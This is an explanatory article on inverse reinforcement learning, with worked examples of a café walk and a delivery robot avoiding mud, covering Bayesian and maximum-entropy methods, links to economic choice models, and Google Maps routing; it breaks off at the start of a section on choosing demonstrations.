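# Inferring an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and counterfactual reasoning

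## What does it mean to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent and the observer may each be a person, a robot or a piece of software. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to situations and actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL works in the other direction, inferring the reward function from the behaviour. Extended versions also estimate what the agent believes, because people act on what they believe to be true.

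An office worker passes a free coffee machine, walks three blocks to a café and finds it closed. A colleague can explain the walk by inferring that the worker wanted that café's coffee and thought the café was open. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. The worker would have used the machine if they had thought the café was open but didn't care for its coffee, or if they had loved its coffee but known it was closed.

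*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* uses a similar walk, but without the closure, to illustrate the core idea of IRL, which is that agents only do what seems worth the effort to them. A colleague who walks that far therefore probably values good coffee highly. When the café is closed, an observer can still infer this desire from the effort, but only by allowing for the worker's mistake. An observer who assumes the worker knew everything has to conclude that the worker wanted to visit a closed café or was walking at random.

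Researchers call the worker the demonstrator, the colleague the observer, and the record of situations and actions a demonstration.

### The decision problem

To turn the colleague's reasoning into a calculation, researchers need a formal description of the worker's situation. Most use the Markov decision process (MDP), which is also the common framework in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning branches of the subject. An MDP has five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, such as at the desk, on the second block or at the café door. The actions are what it can do in each state. The transition model, p(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function, r(s, a), gives the score for taking that action in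 that state, with drawbacks counted as negative scores. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so that at γ = 0.9 a coffee worth 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1 now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The scheme applies to more than situations like the café. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes golf in the same terms. The state includes the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transition model represents the uncertain outcome of a difficult shot, and every stroke has a cost of 1.

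A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The Q-value applies the same idea to a single action: Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a now and continuing well afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

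where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s) is the largest Q-value available in s.

An action can have a negative reward but a high Q-value. The first block of the walk, for example, takes only effort, but it leads to coffee. An observer who sees one step sees only part of a plan, so they cannot infer the reward directly from that step.

A perfectly rational agent would take the action with the highest Q-value every time. That is awkward for the observer, because a single odd step would then rule out every reward function under which the step was a mistake, and real people in what looks like the same situation do different things. The usual repair is softmax choice:

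π(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. Better actions are exponentially more likely, so mistakes occur but costly ones are rare. The number α sets how reliable the agent is: at zero it chooses at random, and as α grows it comes ever closer to always choosing the best action. Suppose the café's coffee is worth 10 to the worker, the machine's coffee is worth 4 and the walk costs 3, and leave discounting aside. If the worker knows the café is open, the Q-values are 7 for walking and 4 for staying, and with α = 1 the worker walks about 95% of the time. If the café's coffee were worth only 6, the figure would be about 27%.

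Researchers agree more on the softmax formula than on what it means. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually suppose that the agent always picks its best option but that the observer cannot see part of the reward, such as a worker's wish for some air that day. If the hidden part follows the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the softmax formula. In machine learning, the randomness belongs to the agent. Some methods treat it as error, and others as a built-in preference for varied behaviour, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify on economic grounds. A helpful assistant ought to prevent unusual choices if they are errors, but on the economists' reading such choices are right for the person who makes them.

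### When the agent cannot see everything

In an MDP the agent always knows what state it is in. The worker doesn't, since "café open" and "café closed" look the same from the desk. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case. It adds a set of observations and the probability p(o | s) of making observation o in state s. With no direct view of the state, the agent acts on a belief, b(s), which is the probability it assigns to each state, and its policy runs from beliefs to actions. After each observation Bayes' rule revises the belief:

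new b(s) ∝ p(o | s) × old b(s),

where ∝ means "in proportion to", so that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. If the state may have changed in the meantime, the agent first runs the old belief through the transition model.

Suppose the worker leaves the desk 90% sure that the café is open, and gets no coffee if it is closed. The walk then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, which is still higher than the 4 from the machine. From across the street, the windows look dark. If open cafés look dark from there 5% of the time and closed ones 90% of the time, the worker's confidence that the café is open drops from 90% to about 33%. The café turns out to be closed, so the worker has walked three blocks for no coffee despite reasoning correctly at every stage. The framework can also explain actions taken only to gain information, such as telephoning first.

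A figure on a grid takes a roundabout way to a vegetarian café. A noodle shop on the map is closed, and the observer doesn't know whether the figure knew that. One possible explanation of the detour is that the figure wanted noodles. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a very similar case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

An agent can also have beliefs about what its actions do. Someone who knows where the café is and when it opens may still board the wrong tram because they are wrong about where it goes. The transition model that an agent plans with is called its internal model, and it may differ from the true one.

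### Planning backwards

Forward planning means computing what to do from a reward function and a belief. The inverse problem is to infer, from what the agent did, which rewards and beliefs would have led to it. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision, which people often describe as inverse graphics. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, and the eye and brain have to recover the scene from the image. In the Bayesian version, the observer scores each combination of desire and belief by multiplying how plausible it was beforehand by how likely it makes the observed actions.

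The café example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the observer considers two strengths of desire and two beliefs, initially thinks all four combinations are equally likely, and then sees the worker set off.

| Worth of the café's coffee | Worker's belief that it is open | Chance of walking | Observer's probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 88% | 74% |
| 10 | 50% | 12% | 10% |
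| 6 | 90% | 17% | 14% |
| 6 | 50% | 2% | 2% |

After seeing one walk, the observer goes from finding every pair on the list equally likely to being fairly confident that the worker both likes the coffee and expects to get it. But part of that confidence comes from the list being short. A worker who values the coffee at 30 and believes there is a 30% chance that the café is open would be exactly as likely to make the walk as one described by the pair in the top row. This trade-off between belief and desire is among the hardest problems in the field.

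Even when an agent has no false beliefs, several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand nobody noticed, or she may be behaving erratically. The inverse problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data alone do not determine the answer, so the observer has to assume something about what sorts of goals people have.

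### Why look for a reward at all?

A simpler way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, and does not need to assume that the actions were any good. A program that copied the office worker would learn to walk three blocks at eleven o'clock. If the café closed for good, it would keep walking there, whereas a program that had inferred the worker's preference for good coffee, and knew about the closure, could look for another café.

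In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) give two uses for a recovered reward function, which are teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A simpler reason to infer a reward function is that people often cannot write it down. Chess is easy, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but there is no obvious formula for scrambling an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work on learning from human preferences.

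Economists want to know what people would do under a policy that no government has tried. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any direct evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study, co-written by Rust, that estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax. The study then used these preferences to predict how the same people would buy and trade cars under other rates, which it could not have done with only a summary of their past behaviour.

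Rewards inferred in one environment may not carry over to another. Rawat and Rust point out that two reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well in one environment but predict different behaviour in another. A self-driving car that learned its rewards from city traffic may therefore drive badly on country roads.

### Three kinds of counterfactual

The Danish forecast concerns a world that did not exist. Observers also use counterfactuals in other ways, comparing things that did not happen with what did, and these uses are easy to confuse.

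An alternative behaviour is something else the demonstrator could have done in the same world. The worker could have used the office coffee machine, which is largely why the walk to the café is evidence of a taste for its coffee. If the office had no coffee, the same walk might show only a need for caffeine. The softmax choice formula includes this comparison, since its denominator contains the Q-value of every action the agent didn't take.

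An alternative outcome is what would have happened if the demonstrator had taken a different action. When a doctor chooses one treatment, nobody sees how that patient would have fared on the other. Even an observer who knows which treatments were available has to estimate the missing result before explaining the choice by the doctor's priorities, and an error in that estimate will carry over into the inferred priorities.

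In an alternative environment, the demonstrator's desires stay the same but the world around them changes, such as when the café moves, a road closes or the tax falls. The observer predicts what the demonstrator would do, and the prediction can be checked if the change happens. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used inferred goals to predict how an agent would act once the constraints around it changed. The observer also has to decide which of the demonstrator's beliefs change along with the world. If the café moves and nobody tells the worker, the worker will walk to the old address.

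### Where the idea came from

Three research traditions arrived at this problem largely independently. The oldest, structural econometrics, tries to recover the preferences behind economic behaviour instead of only summarising the behaviour. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust conceded that few readers would care about Zurcher or his engines for their own sake, but used the case as a simple, concrete illustration of a method. Rawat and Rust trace a related idea in control theory back even further, to work by Kalman in 1964.

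In machine learning, Ng and Russell set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also identified its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

Cognitive scientists took up this problem to explain how ordinary people infer one another's beliefs and desires. The 2005 paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum already contained the main idea. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, named it, and the 2009 paper explained it at length. Economists and engineers want to recover what the demonstrator really values, whereas cognitive scientists want a model that reaches the same conclusions as human observers, even when those observers are wrong.

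All three traditions began by setting false beliefs aside. Economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. The 2009 models gave the agent a full view of its surroundings, so its beliefs could not be false. None of these assumptions can account for the closed café. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) then inferred beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added a third unknown, what the agent had been able to see.

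## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a goal from demonstrations?

A delivery robot carries parcels across a yard with a patch of mud in the middle. Each step takes the robot one unit of effort, and crossing the mud takes an extra m units, where m is unknown to the observer. On Monday the way round the mud is 2 steps longer than the way through it, and the robot goes round. On Tuesday a parked van makes the way round 4 steps longer, and the robot drives through.

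If the robot always takes the best route, Monday's detour means that the mud is at least as bad as 2 extra steps, so m ≥ 2. Tuesday's crossing means that m ≤ 4. From these two routes, the observer can infer only that m is between 2 and 4. The main IRL methods differ in how they pick an answer from such a range, and in how they handle a robot that occasionally takes the wrong route.

### The optimality inequalities

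Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Researchers call the set of reward functions that make a demonstration optimal its behaviour equivalence class. For the robot, this class is the interval from 2 to 4.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides, derives the general form from the rule that an optimal action has the highest Q-value in its state. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is action 1. Write R for the list of rewards, V for the list of values and Pₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so

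V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Action 1 is optimal if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, which means P₁V ≥ PₐV for every a. Putting the two together gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The observer knows everything in this expression except R, so each rejected action in each state gives one linear inequality on the rewards, just as Monday and Tuesday each gave one on m.

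Fixing the cost of a step at 1 hid a difficulty. If the observer doesn't know that cost either, and calls it c, the two days show only that 2c ≤ m ≤ 4c, and c = m = 0 satisfies this perfectly well. A robot that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any other route, so a reward of zero everywhere explains every demonstration ever made. Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for the reward function that makes the demonstrated actions win by the widest margin. They maximised

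Σ [Q(s, 1) − best other Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over the states. They also capped the size of any single reward. The term with λ penalises large rewards and so favours solutions in which most states have a reward of zero.

The robot example shows how arbitrary the choice can be. Counting only the two points where the robot had a decision to make, the margins are m − 2 on Monday and 4 − m on Tuesday. Their sum is 2 whatever m is, so the penalty alone determines m and lowers it to 2, where the robot would have been indifferent on Monday. Maximising the smaller of the two margins would give m = 3 instead. The robot's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either value.

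A single mistaken demonstration can also leave the inequalities with no solution. If the robot goes round on a day when the detour is 5 steps, perhaps because of a sensor fault, then m must be at least 5 and at most 4, which is impossible. A robotics course at Brown University (2024) teaches one fix, which is to replace the strict constraints with penalties for violating them. But margin methods in general, as Rawat and Rust explain, assume the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, and real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes bad.

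### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a more practical aim. They wanted a program to do a task as well as an expert, and they showed that it can do so without finding the expert's reward function. Their motivating example was motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, keeping clear of the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although they could both drive, they did not believe they could specify how much weight each of these factors should get.

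They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w lists the reward weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to accumulate:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

Since the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a policy is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good under every set of weights. A learner that doesn't know the expert's weights can still perform within ε of the expert if its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's and the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1.

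The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is smaller than ε. A simpler "projection" version sets the new weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the nearest point on a line through the earlier results.

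In the robot example, the two features are extra steps and mud crossings, each averaged over Monday and Tuesday without discounting. The robot's own averages are 1 extra step and 0.5 crossings. The projection version starts from a policy of always driving through the mud and runs as follows.

| Round | Weight on an extra step | Weight on a mud crossing | Best policy under these weights | Average extra steps, crossings |
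|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | always drive through | 0, 1 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.5 | always go round | 3, 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.15 | round on Monday, through on Tuesday | 1, 0.5 |

The round 1 weights make no sense, because they reward the robot for going further. But they produce a policy that errs in the opposite direction from the starting policy. The round 2 weights penalize mud three times as heavily as a step. The resulting policy matches the robot exactly, so the algorithm stops.

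The calculation gives 3 because that is the value of m at which always driving through the mud and always going round it are equally good over the two days. The robot's true m could be different. A robot with an m of 2.2 would have behaved identically on both days and led to the same calculation. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward and that their guarantee covers only performance. On a day with a 3-step detour, a robot with m = 2.2 would drive through and one with m = 3.8 would go round, and a learner trained on Monday and Tuesday has no basis for choosing between them.

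The guarantee comes with bounds. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, k, and to succeed with probability 1 − δ it is enough to see

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The bound is generous. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and γ = 0.99, in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. For those settings, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible value with 95% confidence.

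### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave up the search for a single answer and computed a probability for every candidate reward function. They used the softmax formula for the demonstrator's choices,

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R)),

where Q* is the Q-value under the best policy for R. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole record, and then by the prior probability of R, gives the posterior probability of R, up to a constant.

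Suppose the observer considers only m = 1 and m = 3, finds them equally likely at the outset, and takes α = 1. On Monday going round costs 2 and driving through costs m, so

P(round | m) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻ᵐ) = 1 / (1 + e²⁻ᵐ).

The probability that the robot takes the 2-step detour is 27% if m = 1 and 73% if m = 3. With equal priors, the probability of m = 3 after Monday is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. If the robot takes the same detour again, the probability of m = 3 rises to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or 88%. The robot's choices never rule out m = 1, because a robot with m = 1 might still take the detour by mistake.

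Tuesday's crossing hardly changes this. Under both candidates, the robot would probably avoid a 4-step detour (95% and 73%), so the probability of m = 3 only falls from 88% to 85%. How much a demonstration teaches depends on which explanations the observer is considering, and the crossing matters much more if m = 5 is one of them. If all three candidates start out equally likely, Monday alone makes m = 5 the most likely, at 49%. After Tuesday, m = 3 leads with 51%, and the other two have about a quarter each.

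The inference depends just as much on α. An observer who thinks the robot is highly reliable and sets α = 5 becomes 99% sure that m = 3 after one detour. With α = 0.1, the same detour raises their confidence from 50% to 52%.

The prior matters too, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest several. A uniform prior suits an observer who has no idea what the rewards are. A Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems where most states hardly matter, and a prior with peaks at both ends suits tasks with a few valuable goals. They proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method picks the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, so the penalty in that method amounts to an assumption about what rewards are usually like.

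Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an apprentice loses the least value on average by planning for the mean of the posterior. After two short detours, the mean of m is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76, so the apprentice should accept detours of up to 2 steps and drive through otherwise.

To test the method, they generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One had learnt its policy by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best one, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better policies. But these experts were only mildly imperfect, and none had false beliefs about its world.

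### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), took a different way out of the ambiguity. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the demonstrations. Their principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as possible apart from matching those averages. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the resulting formula for a path ξ:

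P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

where φ(ξ) adds up the features along the path and Z(w) adds up the numerators for all possible paths. Better paths are exponentially more likely, as with softmax choice, but the formula scores whole paths instead of single actions.

The observer fits the weights by adjusting them step by step to make the demonstrated paths more probable. The slope it follows is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals that the current weights predict. Suppose the observer starts at m = 2. The formula predicts 0.50 crossings on Monday and 0.88 on Tuesday, or 1.38 in total, but the robot crossed only once. The observer therefore raises m by the difference, 0.38, to 2.38 and recomputes. The next values are 2.62 and 2.77, and the series approaches 3, where the predicted number of crossings is exactly 1.

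This time the observer gets a single answer, but they should not trust it too much. From Monday's trip alone, the estimate of m grows without limit, because the robot crossed no mud and every finite m predicts some crossing. A prior would have prevented this.

The Bayesian and maximum-entropy formulas agree when there are two routes to choose from each day, but they differ when routes branch. Suppose three routes are equally good, and one turns left at the gate while the other two turn right and separate later. Ramachandran and Amir's formula splits the probability equally at each fork, so the left-hand route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Rawat and Rust consider the uneven split a defect of the Bayesian method, called label bias. That seems right if the three routes are really different, but if the two on the right differ only in which side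 of a lamp post they pass, an even split between left and right seems more sensible.

The 2008 formula is flawed when actions have uncertain results. It scores whole paths, so it gives extra probability to paths that depend on luck, as though the robot could choose how its actions turn out. It therefore predicts that the robot will take too many risks. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

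### The same formula in economics

Maximum-entropy IRL treats randomness in behaviour as a taste for variety, while economists' dynamic discrete choice models attribute it to a part of the reward that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that the two give identical equations, and we can see why from Monday's decision alone.

Suppose that the robot has a taste for varying its behaviour. It goes round with probability p, and picks p to maximise

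−2p − m(1 − p) + σH(p),

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of its choice and σ says how much it likes variety. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = (m − 2)/σ, and therefore

p = 1 / (1 + exp((2 − m)/σ)).

Now suppose the robot has no such taste, but each route has a further advantage or drawback, ε, that the robot can see and the observer can't, such as a frozen puddle or a queue of forklifts. The robot goes round when −2 + ε(round) is greater than −m + ε(through). If both hidden terms follow the extreme value distribution with scale σ, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of going round is again 1 / (1 + exp((2 − m)/σ)). In both cases, σ is 1/α in the softmax formula.

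The match carries over to long plans. In both frameworks the value of a state is

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

which replaces the plain maximum in the usual definition. With m = 3 and σ = 1, Monday's situation is worth −1.69 to the robot, although its cheaper visible route costs 2. The difference comes from the frozen puddles on one reading and from the pleasure of variety on the other. Ramachandran and Amir's model belongs to neither camp, because it treats the randomness as error and computes Q-values as if the agent will make no errors later.

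No amount of data on the same choices can separate these readings, and acting on the wrong one wastes effort. Suppose the owner requires the robot to go round whenever the detour is 2 steps. This rule saves an average of 0.27 units of effort a day if the robot's occasional crossings were mistakes, but adds 0.31 units if they were responses to frozen puddles. The softmax formula can also be read in terms of information. Matejka and McKay (2015), whose result Rawat and Rust describe, derived it for an agent that has to spend effort to find out what its options are worth.

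### The cost of planning

All these methods share a step that takes a lot of computation. To test a candidate reward function, the observer must work out how an agent with that reward would behave, which means solving a planning problem for each candidate. In the Nested Fixed Point algorithm, which Rust devised for economic models, an outer loop searches over rewards and an inner loop solves the whole MDP for each one.

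Policy iteration, a standard planning method, takes few rounds, but the number of operations in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. A yard of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 states, so each round needs on the order of a trillion operations unless the observer can exploit some special structure. Adding a battery gauge with 100 levels multiplies the number of operations by a million.

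One remedy is to reuse earlier computation. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring reward functions and keeps the old policy until it stops being optimal. A few rounds of updates then usually make it optimal again. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a successor, ValueWalk, that moves through candidate values instead of candidate rewards.

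Economists found a more radical shortcut in 1993, when Hotz and Miller noticed that the data already contain the solution to the planning problem. The demonstrator has done the planning, so the observer can estimate its policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state. They can then compute, once, the feature totals F(s, a) that follow from each action under that policy. These are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations with a chosen starting point. The choice probabilities become

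π(a | s) ∝ exp(w · F(s, a) + c(s, a)),

where c is a correction for the hidden part of the reward and the scale σ is 1. Trying new weights now takes a weighted sum instead of a new plan. The price is some precision, since errors in the counted policy carry over into the weights.

This shortcut still needs the transition model to compute F. Model-free estimators learn from the recorded transitions instead. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), whose estimator Rawat and Rust review, use the fact that the mud a robot will meet from now on equals the mud in this step plus the mud from the next step on. They fit F so that this holds across the recorded steps, which avoids both the transition model and the repeated planning. But if the observer knows the form of the transition model, older methods that use it use the same data more efficiently.

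A method called GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains one neural network to estimate Q-values and another to estimate the expected value of the next state. The reward then follows by subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected next value.

It avoids the planning loop but needs an anchor, since the observer must already know the reward of one action in each state.

Adversarial methods train a policy against a classifier that tries to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. They can also work from samples, but the simplest version learns a reward that depends on the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe a test by Fu and colleagues (2018) on a simulated four-legged "ant". With two legs disabled, an ant trained with the simplest version failed completely. A modified method, which separates the reward from the effects of the environment, produced a reward from which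 the damaged ant could learn a new, crawling gait.

### Routes for Google Maps

Road navigation has long been a popular test of IRL. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learnt route preferences from just over 25 taxi drivers and 100,000 miles of driving. They used these preferences to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the start of a trip.

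Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trained reward models on 110 million trips over a road network of about 200 million states. The largest model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train on a cluster. Rawat and Rust report that the work improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide and is, to the best of their knowledge, the largest published real-world application of IRL.

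The headline gains are in the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's, compared with Google's fastest-route model plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share rose from about 43% to 50%, a relative gain of 16%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which had no worldwide data, and comes from a smaller set of test cities.

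Learning rewards instead of a policy made the scale possible. A route-finding policy must specify an action on every road for every destination, whereas a reward function needs only one number per road segment. Google can store those numbers and find routes with an ordinary search program. Barnes and colleagues also divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each.

To reduce the computation needed for planning, they combined two kinds of planner. For the first few steps from the demonstrated route, their model considers all possible paths, as maximum entropy does, and beyond that it assumes the single best path. A horizon of 10 steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than ordinary maximum entropy. They suggest that people may plan similarly, in detail for nearby steps and roughly for those further off. The accuracy results are thin evidence for this,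 since the new algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

Much more of the gain came from the reward model. In the test cities, a simple reward based on road features raised exact matches for driving from 42.7% to 45.5%. Giving every road segment its own adjustable reward and adding a neural network raised the figure to 50.3%. Some of the adjustable rewards compensated for map errors rather than capturing drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This improved the directions, but anyone who read the rewards as a list of what drivers like would have wrongly concluded that they were drawn to that segment.

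The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some of the routes presumably reflect Google's earlier advice as well as the drivers' own preferences. Even so, the project shows that IRL can work at the scale of a real service. It offers less evidence that the recovered rewards are the true ones, because incorrect rewards can still produce the route a driver took.

### What the observer has to assume

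The observer must first know which states and actions the robot had available and how heavily it discounts the future. They also need a list of features that includes everything the robot cares about. If the robot dislikes noise and noise is not on the list, its detours around a generator will look like a dislike of whatever else is nearby. Abbeel and Ng did show that a learner's losses stay in proportion to the size of the part of the reward missing from the list.

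The robot must also be trying to maximise its reward, and any errors or hidden factors must fit the softmax formula at a known level of noise. Ramachandran and Amir exclude an expert who is still exploring or whose policy changes over time. A demonstrator who picks routes to teach a learner would also break the assumption, since the most instructive route may not have the highest reward.

Maximum entropy fits a single reward function to the whole record, so if Monday's trip came from a robot with m = 5 and Tuesday's from a robot with m = 1, it would return 3, which describes neither. Shah and colleagues tested a method for handling such mixtures on a small grid, using 20 unlabelled journeys from two simulated travellers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. The method sorts the journeys into groups while learning each group's weights, and also infers which cells are forbidden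 to everyone. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary cells that neither traveller had visited.

Even when all of this holds, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the observer needs a margin rule, a prior or an anchor to choose among them.

Above all, the observer assumes that the robot's internal model is true, so that the robot planned with the same map and transition probabilities that the observer uses. Model-free estimators also rely on this assumption, because they replace what the demonstrator expected to happen with what did happen. Rawat and Rust point out that this is rational expectations in another form.

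If the robot's map on Monday wrongly showed two patches of mud on the direct route, the robot was comparing 2 extra steps with a penalty of 2m, and its detour shows only that m is at least 1. If the map on Tuesday wrongly showed the way round as blocked, the robot believed it had to drive through the mud, so the crossing puts no upper limit on m. An observer who assumes the map was correct both days will still report that m lies between 2 and 4, when it could be 1 or 50.

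## What do the actions an agent did not take reveal, and can robots use this to teach people?

A robot's route shows what it wants only when compared with the routes it could have taken instead. The delivery robot's detour on Monday was evidence that it wanted to avoid mud only because it could have driven through the mud. If a wall had blocked the direct route, the same detour would have shown nothing about whether the robot wanted to avoid mud.

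Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give an example from driving. On an empty motorway, a self-driving car keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether it puts safety or speed first. A passenger could ride in it for hours and still not know whether it will brake and merge behind another car or speed up and cut in front. They would learn much more from seeing it merge once in traffic.

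An observer usually has to learn from whatever demonstrations are available. But a robot that knows its own reward function can choose situations in which its behaviour reveals that function to a human observer, perhaps an engineer who has to certify the robot, or someone who wants to know how much clutter a robot vacuum will tolerate.

### How much a demonstration leaves open

The behaviour equivalence class of the robot's two routes, meaning the set of reward functions that make them optimal, was a simple interval, with m between 2 and 4. With more features it becomes a region with many sides. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the region by the inequalities

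w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Each step of the demonstration, where the robot took action a in state s, gives one inequality for every other action b it could have taken there. As before, w lists the reward weights, and μ(s, a) lists the expected discounted feature totals after action a in s. These are Ng and Russell's inequalities, written in terms of the reward weights and limited to the states the demonstration passes through.

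Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, which is one side of a flat boundary. The class is the region where all these half-spaces overlap. Each boundary comes from an action b that the robot didn't take.

Suppose the observer knows neither the penalty for a step, c, nor the extra penalty for crossing the mud, M. Monday's detour implies that M ≥ 2c, and the robot took no pointless steps, so c ≥ 0. Doubling both penalties would not change the robot's behaviour, so only their ratio matters. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which also excludes the case where every weight is zero. The possible weights then lie on a circle if there are two features, and on the surface of a sphere if there are three.

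Before any demonstration, all 360° of the circle are possible. Monday's detour leaves an arc of about 27°. On Tuesday the robot crosses instead of taking a 4-step detour, which adds the constraint M ≤ 4c and narrows the arc to 13°. The length of the arc, or the area on the sphere, measures how much uncertainty remains.

Some demonstrations from a robot let an observer infer much more about its rewards than others do. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells, one of them grey, in which every run ends in the top left corner. A run from one starting cell shows that the robot gains nothing from either colour and doesn't prefer grey to white, but it could still be indifferent between them. In a run from the top right corner, the robot has to take a detour to avoid the grey cell, and seeing this narrows the possible reward weights as much as seeing its complete policy would.

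### Choosing what to show

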